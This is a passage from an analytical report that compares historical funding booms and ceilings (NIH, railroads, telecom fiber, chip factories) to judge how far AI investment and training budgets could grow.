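Webb took a larger share of GDP than either ground telescope would, but a smaller share of its parent budget. NASA could move money from other divisions, while NSF's construction account had little to spare. Congress could remove NSF's $1.6 billion limit by enlarging that account, so the limit shows how NSF's overseers ranked telescopes against other research at existing budget levels. It is weak evidence of what the United States could afford.

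An AI developer's parent budget is the money it can collect from customers and investors in a year. The developer splits that money among training, inference, salaries and other costs, so a forecaster can project the total and training's share separately. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on development in 2025, so it has limited room to raise its training budget by changing the split. But a company with fast-growing revenue can increase its total budget much faster than NSF can.

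### Why Webb survived and the American ground telescopes stalled

Webb had a powerful defender in Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. She represented Maryland, where NASA managed the project and the telescope's science center was located. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, was building it in California, and suppliers worked in many other states. Europe and Canada were providing instruments, and Europe was also providing the rocket.

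Astronomers had also agreed on Webb as their next large space telescope. The historian Robert Smith stressed in an interview with The Planetary Society (2022) that projects such as Hubble and Webb require coalitions. He told InnovationNewsDaily that the collider Congress canceled in 1993 never had broad support outside particle physics. Webb had critics in other fields of space science, but no other telescope was competing for the same money.

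The $3 billion that NASA had already spent by 2011 probably helped too, since much of the hardware was complete or in production, although the money already spent on the collider had not saved it.

American astronomers divided their support between GMT and TMT, and each project asked for all the money the Board was willing to spend. Their private and foreign partners could pay for large parts of a telescope but not a whole one. Neither project has yet received federal construction money, which makes it easier for Congress to wait.

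TMT's delay is weaker evidence of a spending limit, because money was not its only obstacle. In 2019, Native Hawaiians and their supporters blocked construction on Mauna Kea, which many of them consider sacred. Dayton (2026) reports in *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents' Vote* that a November 2026 vote by the University of Hawaii's regents opened a new path for the telescope but could lead to more protests.

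## What follows a fast rise: the NIH budget doubling of 1998 to 2003

Unlike American astronomers, who planned ever larger telescopes on budgets that barely grew, biomedical researchers had a budget that grew very fast and then stopped growing. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most public biomedical research in the United States, doubled between fiscal 1998 and 2003, then lost more than a fifth of its purchasing power over the next twelve years. Within three years of the peak, scientists were less likely to win a grant than before the doubling began.

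Unlike the earlier cases, the NIH funds tens of thousands of small projects. It spends about 82% of its budget on grants and contracts that support more than 300,000 researchers at universities, hospitals and other institutions, and another 11% on its own laboratories.

### Eighteen years of budgets

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The last column adjusts for changes in the prices of salaries, supplies and equipment in biomedical research, which have usually risen faster than prices in general.

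| Fiscal year | NIH funding, $ billions | Change from previous year | Billions of 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | 14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | 14.1% | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | 14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | 14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 16.5% | 50.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | 3.2% | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | 2.0% | 49.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | 2.2% | 46.1 |
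| 2008 | 29.6 | 1.5% | 44.7 |
| 2009 | 30.5 | 3.2% | 44.8 |
| 2010 | 31.2 | 2.3% | 44.5 |
| 2011 | 30.9 | −1.0% | 42.8 |
| 2012 | 30.9 | −0.2% | 42.2 |
| 2013 | 29.3 | −5.0% | 39.3 |
| 2014 | 30.1 | 2.8% | 39.6 |
| 2015 | 30.3 | 0.6% | 39.0 |

NIH funding grew by an average of 14.7% a year during the doubling, or 10.9% after inflation. It then shrank by about 2% a year after inflation until 2015, when it was 22% below the peak. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that a bipartisan coalition in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, which would have required growth of only 7.2% a year. The Clinton administration chose five years, and the Bush administration finished the doubling and then recommended the slowdown.

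Congress raised the NIH budget every year from 2016 to 2023, which brought it almost back to its 2003 purchasing power. For 2026, Congress rejected a White House request to cut the budget by 40.6% and provided $47.5 billion, about 10% below the 2003 peak after inflation. The 2027 budget is still in dispute, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

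### How a flat budget cuts new grants

An NIH research grant typically lasts about four years, and the agency usually pays it in yearly installments. Most of each year's budget therefore goes to grants from earlier years:

money for new grants = this year's budget − installments due on earlier grants

Michael Lauer, a senior NIH official, used a hypothetical agency to explain why success rates do not follow the budget, according to NIAID's *Consider a Conceptual Approach to the NIH Budget and Success Rates*. In the similar example used here, every grant costs $100,000 a year for four years. The agency has long had a budget of $400 million, which doubles in five equal steps and then stays flat. Applications rise in proportion to the budget, then keep rising for one more year because new scientists are still arriving.

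| Year | Budget, $ millions | Due on earlier grants, $ millions | New grants | Applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 480 | 300 | 1,800 | 4,800 | 38% |
| 2 | 560 | 380 | 1,800 | 5,600 | 32% |
| 3 | 640 | 460 | 1,800 | 6,400 | 28% |
| 4 | 720 | 540 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 25% |
| 5 | 800 | 540 | 2,600 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 6 | 800 | 620 | 1,800 | 8,800 | 20% |

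In year 6 the agency has as much money as in year 5 but can start 31% fewer grants. During the rise, each year's budget increase pays for 800 new grants in addition to those that replace expiring ones. Once the increases stop, money for new grants comes only from expiring ones, and the success rate falls below its level before the doubling, even though the budget is twice as large.

Inflation makes the drop worse. If every grant costs 3% more in year 6, the agency can start about 1,570 new ones, 40% fewer than the year before. If the budget had instead doubled over ten years and there were no inflation, new grants would have fallen by only 18% when growth stopped.

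The drop happens because the agency pays for grants in installments. An agency that had always paid for each grant in full at the start could fund 2,000 grants in year 5 and another 2,000 in year 6. Switching to up-front payment is expensive, though, because the old installments are still due. The NIH began paying for more grants up front in 2025. It spent its whole budget that year, but the number of new and renewed grants fell by 19%, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The number nearly recovered in 2026.

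The NIH could not save money during the doubling for use after growth stopped, because it generally has to commit each year's money within that year. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* adds that the size and speed of the doubling surprised biomedical scientists, so they had little chance to plan for its end.

### Scientists and laboratories

Jaffe's *Double research funding?* reports that universities responded to the doubling by training more scientists, expanding laboratories and building new ones. Buildings take years to finish and decades to pay off, and grants help cover their running costs. A university that had built for continued growth therefore needed its scientists to win more grants just as the NIH was awarding fewer.

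The demographer Michael Teitelbaum described a feedback loop in US research funding. Grants pay for graduate students and postdocs (scientists with recent doctorates who work in a senior researcher's laboratory), and some of them later apply for grants of their own. More funding now therefore increases demand for funding several years later. On his account, another large increase would relieve the shortage only temporarily.

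Freeman and Van Reenen explain the same problem with a model that economists use for business investment:

scientists this year = new scientists + (1 − share leaving) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 5% leave each year, and it grows by 100 a year until it has 1,500. In the fifth year it recruits 170 people, 100 for growth and 70 to replace those who leave. In the sixth it needs only 75 replacements. Recruitment falls by more than half even though the field has not shrunk, and most of the loss falls on people just finishing their training.

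Rapid growth also brings adjustment costs, such as disrupted laboratories and rushed hiring. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise more than proportionally with the size of the yearly increase. If they rise with its square, the total adjustment cost of adding 500 scientists over ten years is half that of adding them over five. The square is a convenient assumption, but they cite several studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other investment.

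### Success rates and careers

The main NIH grant for an individual scientist's laboratory is the R01. Freeman and Van Reenen compiled these figures for applications to start new projects and to renew existing ones:

| Fiscal year | Applications for new projects | Awards | Success rate | Average award | Success rate for renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 | 47.6% |
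| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 | 49.4% |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 | 35.0% |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 | 37.5% |

The NIH used much of the doubling to make grants larger. The average award for a new project grew by 59% between 1997 and 2003, before adjusting for inflation, while the number of awards grew by 30%. Success rates therefore hardly improved, even while the budget was growing.

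From 2003 to 2006 the NIH's purchasing power fell by only 7%, but it made 20% fewer awards for new projects. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) found the same pattern in simple mathematical models, where modest budget changes had large effects on researchers. Applications for new projects rose by 18% over those three years. If applications had stayed at the 2003 level, the success rate would have fallen only to 19.3%, so the loss of awards explains about 60% of its decline and the extra applications explain the rest.

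Some of those extra applications came from scientists applying more than once. Successful applicants for new projects submitted an average of 1.7 applications per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Scientists who might have to close their laboratories have good reason to reapply when the odds worsen, but repeat applications lower the success rate further and take up applicants' and reviewers' time. The success rate partly recovered in 2007 because the NIH trimmed existing grants to pay for new ones.

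The success rate for all NIH research project grants, a broader group than R01s, fell from above 30% to 20% or less within a couple of years of the doubling's end, and has stayed near that level despite the budget increases since 2016 (Berg 2026, *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*). Berg, who directed one of the NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, also finds that applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, the number of scientists who applied at least once in a five-year period rose from about 60,000 in the period ending in 2003 to almost 90,000 in the one ending in 2015. About 27,500 won a grant in each period, so the share who succeeded fell from 46% to 31%.

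The success rate of scientists seeking their first R01 grant fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. Those who succeeded also waited longer, since the share who won with their original proposal fell from 49% in 2003 to 28% in 2007. The NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their lead scientists.

The rising age at which scientists win their first R01 is weaker evidence against the doubling, although critics often cite it. The average age was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005, so the rise began long before the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute the rise mostly to a system that favors established scientists and keeps younger ones working in established scientists' laboratories as postdocs. They criticize the NIH for not using the extra money to reverse this trend.

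### Was the research worth it?

Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that most scientists think the doubling considerably increased the rate of biomedical discovery, but the effect is hard to find in publication counts. American laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, with no clear jump. The life sciences' share of American scientific papers did not rise, although their share of research money did. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning led to only slightly more publications.

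That study probably understates what the funding produced. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) uses employment records to link grants to everyone who worked on them, and finds that the largest effects are on papers that do not list the scientist in charge as an author. A comparison of grant winners' own papers would miss those papers. Counting papers also gives a major discovery the same weight as a minor one, and nobody can observe what researchers would have published without the doubling.

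Steadier growth would have given NIH almost as much money. In the decade before the doubling, its funding rose by 40% after consumer inflation, or about 3.4% a year. If funding had kept growing at that rate, the agency would have received about $700 billion in 2024 dollars from 1999 to 2015, and its 2015 budget would have been $53 billion. It actually received $734 billion, only 5% more, and its 2015 budget was $39 billion. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the doubling, because research prices rose faster than consumer prices and Congress might not have kept up the old trend through the deficits of those years. Getting the money earlier was also valuable if it brought treatments sooner. Even so, the doubling mostly changed when the money arrived, and the timing made it harder to use well.

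### Growth, commitments and ceilings

The NIH's experience applies to any budget that grows quickly while taking on long commitments, including an AI developer's if it has signed multi-year contracts for data centers. If the committed part cannot shrink, then:

percentage cut in uncommitted spending = percentage cut in the budget ÷ uncommitted share of the budget

In year 6 of the example, installments take 77.5% of the budget, so each 1% cut would remove 4.4% of new grants. A forecaster who expects growth to slow therefore needs to know how much of the budget is already committed, and for how long. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising research spending gradually toward a chosen share of GDP and having universities set aside part of each grant to support researchers when growth ends.

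The doubling provides much less evidence about a spending ceiling. Growth ended when the budget reached a target that politicians had chosen in advance, and the NIH kept much of the increase. Even in 2015, its purchasing power was 30% above the 1998 level. Congress was also willing to exceed the 2003 peak. In 2009 it gave the NIH more than $10 billion in stimulus money on top of its regular budget, enough to lift funding above the peak for two years if the agency spread it evenly.

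The NIH budget rose from 0.15% of GDP in 1998 to 0.24% in 2003, nearly two-thirds of Apollo's peak-year share, and has since fallen back to about 0.15%. As with particle physics, applying the peak share to today's GDP overestimates the current budget, in this case by about $29 billion.

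## Adding private investment booms: railroads, electrification and telecom fiber

Congress chose how fast the NIH would grow and when the growth would stop, but nobody made those choices for the American railroads of the 1870s or the fiber-optic networks of the 1990s. Private investors supplied most of the money because they expected customers to pay for the service, and building continued until investors lost confidence or ran out of credit. AI companies also raise money against future revenue, so many analysts use infrastructure booms rather than science projects to judge how far AI investment could rise.

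The most widely reported comparison comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School. He drafted the paper in March and revised it for a Brookings Institution conference in September. He argues that AI resembles earlier booms because a technology with many uses requires a large physical network, which companies must pay for before they know how much customers will use it.

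Governments helped fund some of these booms. The transcontinental railroads had government loans and land grants, as the journalist Derek Thompson notes. Fuel taxes paid for most of the interstate highways, so the highways are poor evidence of what private investors will spend. All the shares below cover a whole industry, so they are comparable with industry capex or a country's AI investment, not with one developer's training budget.

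### Average and peak-year shares

The table separates averages over a whole boom from shares in its costliest year. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* gives the September averages for railroads and telecom. The other September figures come from Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, and Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*. The peak-year shares come from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*

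| US boom | Average share, March draft | Average share, September version | Peak-year share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | Not given | About 1% or less | Not given |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 6.0% (1870) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | About 1% or less | Not given |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | About 1% | 2.0% (1964) |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) |

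Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases. This matters for telecom, where the revised average implies roughly $235 billion more spending than the earlier draft's average over the same eight years, when GDP totaled about $79 trillion.

The 1.2% peak comes from publicly traded telecom service companies, which raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of that year's GDP. Tunguz's figure of $226 billion is the same sum in 2025 dollars. Spending was 0.6% of GDP in 1995 and fell steeply after 2000, so this series could not have averaged 1.10%. The March average of 0.8% fits it much better. The September figure of 1.10% probably covers a wider set of companies or equipment, so a forecaster should not pair it with the 1.2% peak.

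The highway figures must include roads outside the interstate system. The government's final estimate of the system's cost was about $129 billion. Even if all of that had been spent by 1973, spending would have averaged only 0.9% of GDP from 1956 to 1973, and construction continued for years afterward.

Comparisons with AI sometimes mix average and peak shares. In an article about the March draft, Columbia Business School described Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8% projection for AI as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak." The draft's 2.4% figure for railroads is an average over a quarter-century that included a severe depression, and railroad investment was well above that in its best years.

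### Why railroad estimates range from 2% to 6%

Van Nieuwerburgh's revised average of 2.24% rests on $4.3 billion of railroad construction between 1870 and 1890, according to Henderson. The $4.3 billion excludes locomotives and cars, so he thinks the average may be too low. Ahamed, a financial historian who has written a book on the crash of 1873, puts the boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3% of GDP in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026).

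Earlier decades look similar. In an online forum, a commenter called tripletao quotes a William & Mary working paper that puts railroad investment at about 2.5% of GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.93% in the 1850s. The paper also gives 4.31% for 1848 to 1854, but doesn't make clear whether that includes spending from earlier years. The commenter was looking for a source for the claim that railroads once took about 20% of GDP, and had not found one. The 20% figure would be more plausible as a share of all investment.

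Tunguz's 6% comes, via an investment firm, from the economist Melville Ulmer's reconstruction of railroad spending for the National Bureau of Economic Research, published in *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960). Figures for single years in this series call for caution because Ulmer sampled railroad accounts only about every third year. He filled in the years between using miles of track, which he acknowledged was a poor guide to spending. The series also begins in 1870, the supposed peak, so it cannot show whether spending was higher in 1869. Later researchers reconstructed railroad capital from track and equipment and found that it moved differently from Ulmer's estimates.

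Track mileage provides a rough check on the 6% figure. American railroads added about 117,000 miles from 1870 to 1890, so $4.3 billion is about $37,000 a mile. They built some 6,000 miles in 1870. At the average cost, that is $220 million, or just under 3% of a GDP of about $7.8 billion. Even in the record year of 1887, when they built about 13,000 miles, the share is less than 4%. Including rolling stock and the higher prices of 1870 would bring the 1870 estimate closer to 6%, but probably not all the way.

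Tunguz's table also lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP in 1945, which repeats the error behind Carey's 1%. His railroad figure may avoid that error, but it needs better support before anyone uses it as a ceiling. A peak of 3% to 5% of GDP for railroad investment is easier to defend.

### Britain's railway mania

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was larger relative to its economy than any American boom. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7% of GDP. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's total of 40% of one year's GDP over the decade.

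Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the mania, argues that investors had enough information to see the losses coming. They knew the traffic and revenue of existing railways. The planned lines needed far more traffic than the country was likely to supply, but investors kept believing in them until the lines opened and revenue fell short of expectations.

British railway share prices peaked in 1845, two years before construction spending did. Investors had bought shares for a small deposit and owed the rest in installments as building progressed, so companies could keep collecting money after investors lost confidence. By 1850 construction spending had fallen by more than half. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorized at the height of the mania. The lines they did build became a large part of the national network, though many shareholders earned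 much less than they expected.

The British case shows that private investors can put 7% of GDP into one technology in a single year, about twice the American railroad share estimated from track figures. Spending was above half its peak for only about four years, so the case does not show that investors can sustain that level for long.

### How the American railroad boom ended

American railroads depended heavily on European investors. Mark Higgins, a financial historian whom Henderson interviewed, says most of the capital in the 1800s was foreign. In 1873, a financial crisis in Europe led investors to sell their railroad bonds, and there were more bonds for sale than buyers would take. Jay Cooke's Philadelphia bank, which had been selling bonds for the transcontinental Northern Pacific, failed that September. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt, and a five-year depression followed, according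 to Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

Railroad construction peaked at more than 7,000 miles a year in the early 1870s, then fell by about three-quarters, to under 2,000 miles, by 1875. Tight credit was the immediate cause, but companies had also built many lines ahead of the farms and towns that were supposed to use them.

Railroad investment recovered after the fall, moving in what Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, called "towering waves." The 13,000 miles built in 1887 were nearly double the earlier peak. Because the economy had grown so much in between, spending at each peak was probably around 3.5% of GDP by the cost-per-mile estimate. Two peaks at a similar level are better evidence of a ceiling than one, though the estimate assumes that a mile of track cost the same in both booms. After a second crash in 1893, courts took control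 of companies with about a quarter of the country's track.

Bankruptcy wiped out many railroad investors, but the trains usually kept running under court supervision. Higgins says Americans bought distressed lines cheaply because they knew which ones were good. Track from the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s and later, and locomotives and cars lasted 20 to 40 years, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Farmers in Iowa could ship grain to Chicago whoever owned the line, so investors' losses overstate the loss to the economy.

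Even a durable asset can lose its customers to a newer technology. Railroads made many canals redundant within a few decades, as EconoFact points out.

Electrification had no comparable crash of its own. Most electric utilities had local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices, so rivals rarely built two power networks on the same street. Investment fell steeply only in the Depression, which also brought down several heavily indebted companies that controlled groups of utilities. Electrification is the best American example of a private build-out that lasted, with investment at about 1% of GDP for two decades, less than half the railroads' share.

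### How the telecom boom ended

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition just as internet use was growing rapidly. New and established companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable across the country, often along the same routes. Digging accounted for most of the expense, so they laid many more strands than they needed.

Their plans relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, examined the available data at the time and found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, annual doubling multiplies traffic by eight, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000, so companies had built for about 250 times as much traffic as the actual growth rate would produce.

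New equipment worsened the fiber surplus by sending many colors of light through one strand at once, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. In 2002 only 2.7% of the fiber was in use. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, revenue could not cover interest payments, and lenders withdrew. By 2003 telecom companies had cut capital spending by more than half from its 2000 level.

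The fiber remained useful, and new owners got it for very little. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, listed assets of about $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million. Cheap capacity later helped online video and cloud computing grow.

Telecom investors stopped because expected revenue did not arrive, long before the economy ran short of savings to lend. Telecom spending in 2000 was only about half the railroads' long-run average as a share of GDP, so a ceiling based on the railroads would have given no warning that the boom was ending.

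### Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for AI

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI investment will be larger than any of these booms relative to the economy. He starts with a 200-megawatt campus, which needs about $2.2 billion for the data center, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

Van Nieuwerburgh's September version then multiplies this by the capacity he expects developers to build:

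investment in 2025–2032 = gigawatts completed by 2032 × cost per gigawatt + early spending on later projects

He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. His total is $10.3 trillion, so the other $2.8 trillion or so must go to another 117 gigawatts that open after 2032. That is 58% of their full cost, if costs per gigawatt stay constant. The $10.3 trillion is 3.63% of total GDP over the eight years.

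The March draft's simpler calculation assumed 200 gigawatts of new capacity for $8.2 trillion and nominal GDP growth of 5% a year, which put average annual spending at 2.8% of GDP. But the draft spread the cost over eight years while describing construction over seven, from 2026 to 2032. Over seven years, the average would be about 3.1%. The assumed growth rate matters much less. At 5% growth, the September total works out to 3.5% of GDP, barely below the published figure.

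The outcome depends almost entirely on how many gigawatts developers finish. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that 227 of the 527 gigawatts in his model, or 43%, never open. Developers of American data centers have historically abandoned about a third of planned projects, so his assumption is more cautious than the record. But those projects were smaller, and power was easier to obtain.

The table shows how the average share changes if less gets built, holding his cost per gigawatt and GDP path constant. Tiarsmith reports the $9 trillion version.

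| Case | Investment, 2025–2032 | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| September projection | $10.3 trillion | 3.63% |
| Variant reported in October | $9 trillion | 3.22% |
| No spending before 2033 on projects that open later | $7.5 trillion | 2.6% |
| A third less investment than projected | $6.9 trillion | 2.4% |
| Half the projected investment | $5.2 trillion | 1.8% |

Investment would have to fall 38% short of the projection to drop to the railroads' 2.24%, and 70% short to match the September telecom average of 1.10%. So AI could miss the forecast by a wide margin and still rank second among these booms, behind the railroads.

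Such a shortfall is quite possible because most of the projected spending has yet to happen. By Epoch AI's measure, American AI infrastructure investment was about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. If the average for 2025 and 2026 is 1%, investment would have to average about 4.4% of GDP over the following six years to reach $10.3 trillion. That is higher than the estimate from track mileage for the railroads' best years, but lower than Britain's 1847 peak.

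The physical requirements are also large. Schneider puts current capacity at about 57 gigawatts, so the country would have to more than quadruple it by 2032. Running 183 gigawatts continuously would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of what the United States now generates. Van Nieuwerburgh lists power connections, local permits and the supply of advanced chips as possible bottlenecks. He notes that if these bottlenecks slowed construction, the owners of existing data centers could gain from reduced competition. Lenders to unfinished projects would lose, because their repayment depends on rent from computing equipment that might never arrive.

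Credit problems could end the AI boom, as they ended the earlier ones. The largest cloud companies' capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow, and Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, describe a shift toward debt. Lenders will want evidence of revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in around $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year until 2032. It would then equal about 9% of US GDP, although some of the customers would be abroad.

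## A limit tied to industry revenue: chip factories and Rock's law

Chipmakers pay for new factories mostly out of sales, unlike railroad and telecom companies, which stopped building when investors withdrew. Each generation of chips has needed a more expensive factory than the last, and since the 1970s people in the industry have predicted that the rising cost would halt progress. Progress has continued so far, but most of the companies that once built the most advanced factories no longer do.

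### Rock's law

A chip factory prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon, called wafers, and cuts each wafer into chips. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Rock's law is the related observation that the cost of a leading-edge factory doubles about every four years.

The law is named after Arthur Rock, an investor who sat on Intel's board from the start. The blog Conversable Economist (2025) dates it to around 1965, the year of Moore's law. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, showed factory costs rising steeply but did not mention Rock. Some writers call this pattern Moore's second law. Moore (1996), in *Nanometers and Gigabucks*, credited Rock with noticing that the cost of processing a single wafer was growing exponentially, but gave no doubling time.

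The figures below are not adjusted for inflation. The 1997 figure comes from Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, and the 2003 figure comes from a trade magazine quoted in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*. The next two come from EPFL, a Swiss university, and the last comes from *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025).

| Year | Factory | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Intel's first, including its first products and processes | $3 million |
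| 1995 | Typical leading-edge factory | $1.5 billion |
| 1997 | Intel, New Mexico | $2.7 billion |
| 2003 | Typical leading-edge factory | $4 billion |
| 2010 | TSMC's Fab 15, Taiwan (start of construction) | $9.3 billion |
| 2015 | Most expensive factory then planned | $14 billion |
| 2025 | Typical leading-edge factory | $15 billion to $20 billion |

The doubling time between two dates is:

doubling time = years between them ÷ log₂(later cost ÷ earlier cost)

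From 1968 to 1995 the cost of a factory rose 500-fold, doubling every three years, but much of that rise was inflation. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, puts the cost of a factory in 1966 at $14 million in 1995 dollars. The cost reached $1.5 billion in 1995, which gives a doubling time of 4.3 years. Corrected for inflation, then, Rock's law held well for about three decades.

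Rock's law has not held since 1995. From then to 2025, the cost of a factory doubled only every eight or nine years, or every 11 to 13 years after adjusting for inflation. If the cost had kept doubling every four years, a new factory would have cost about $270 billion in 2025. Newer factories also use wafers with more than twice the area, so the cost per unit of capacity has risen even more slowly.

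Forecasters who extrapolated the law therefore overestimated costs. Schaller expected a $10 billion factory by 2005. *Why Quantum Information Processing*, a 2003 paper, assumed that factory costs double with every chip generation and projected a cost of $40 billion by 2010. That is more than four times the cost of the factory that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, began building that year.

### Why factories became so expensive

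Most of the money goes into machines. The most expensive are lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. Moore recalled that one cost $12,000 when Intel was founded in 1968 and about $7 million by 1996. The newest type can cost more than $400 million, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026).

Each chip also takes more steps to make. Smaller transistors need more layers of wiring to connect them, and each layer adds several rounds of depositing, printing and etching. Intel's 1996 process had four layers of metal, and the one described in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) had seven.

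The building accounted for a fifth to a third of a chip factory's $1.5 billion cost in 1996. The air inside has to be extremely clean because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. In Moore's example, a wafer of large chips yields about three good ones if it has one defect per square centimeter, and about 70 if it has a tenth as many.

Finally, a small factory leaves expensive equipment idle. The machines work at different speeds, so a plant might need two of one kind and seven of another to keep them all busy. Moore put the efficient size at about 5,000 wafers a week.

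### Cost per factory and cost per chip

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper chips. If the cost of a factory doubles every four years while the number of transistors it makes doubles every two, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years.

Moore's figures for lithography allow a rough check. Between 1968 and 1996 the price of a machine rose almost 600-fold, while the number of wafers it processed an hour stayed about the same. But the wafers had 16 times the area, so the machine cost per unit of area rose only about 36-fold. Line widths halved every six years, which would have fit roughly 650 times as many components into the same area. The machine cost of printing one component therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its 1968 level. The saving on a finished chip was smaller because later chips needed more layers.

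Large sales volumes spread the cost further. Moore estimated that making the chips for 100 million personal computers a year would take 40 factories costing $60 billion. That is $600 for each computer made per year, or $120 per computer if the factories stayed current for five years. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1998) also attributes falling transistor prices to "enormous" volumes, even though it describes factory costs as doubling every three years.

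The same distinction applies in AI between the price of a training run and the price of a FLOP. A training budget can rise steeply while each FLOP gets cheaper, and customers may be willing to pay for the larger budget because of the cheaper FLOPs.

### The limit that people predicted

According to Schaller, Intel co-founder Robert Noyce wrote in 1977 that economics was more likely than physics to stop miniaturization. *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* (Rupp and Selberherr, 2010) makes the same argument.

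Moore gave the most detailed version of this argument in 1995. He warned that capital costs were rising "far faster than revenue," and that revenue could not keep up for long because the chip industry was becoming a noticeable part of the world economy. The industry had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on its trend would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. Moore said he would be surprised if it grew much beyond 1%. Growth did slow, as he expected, and world chip sales in 2025 were about $790 billion, roughly 0.7% of world output.

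The table compares the cost of one factory with the revenue available to pay for it. Intel was the largest chip manufacturer in 1995, and TSMC was in 2025.

| | 1995 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading-edge factory | $1.5 billion | $15 billion to $20 billion |
| World chip sales | $150 billion | $790 billion |
| Factory as a share of world chip sales | 1.0% | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Largest manufacturer's revenue | $16 billion | $122 billion |
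| Factory as a share of that revenue | 9% | 12% to 16% |

Factory costs grew faster than industry revenue, as Moore feared, but the cost of one factory as a share of that revenue only about doubled in 30 years. Under Rock's law, one factory in 2025 would have cost a third of the industry's revenue. Nobody could have built it, so the trend had to change, and much of the change came from slower growth in factory costs. Factory cost as a share of the largest manufacturer's revenue rose even less, and TSMC's growth in 2026 has brought it back to about 9% to 11%.

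Schaller quotes the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson as expecting the price per transistor to bottom out between 2003 and 2005, after which shrinking transistors would be pointless. But the slide deck *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (Hutcheson, 2006) still described the cost of a transistor as falling almost in proportion to the growth in the number of transistors on each chip.

### How the industry kept paying

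Chipmakers first shared the cost. By 1996 IBM was building a factory with Toshiba, and Motorola was building one with Siemens.

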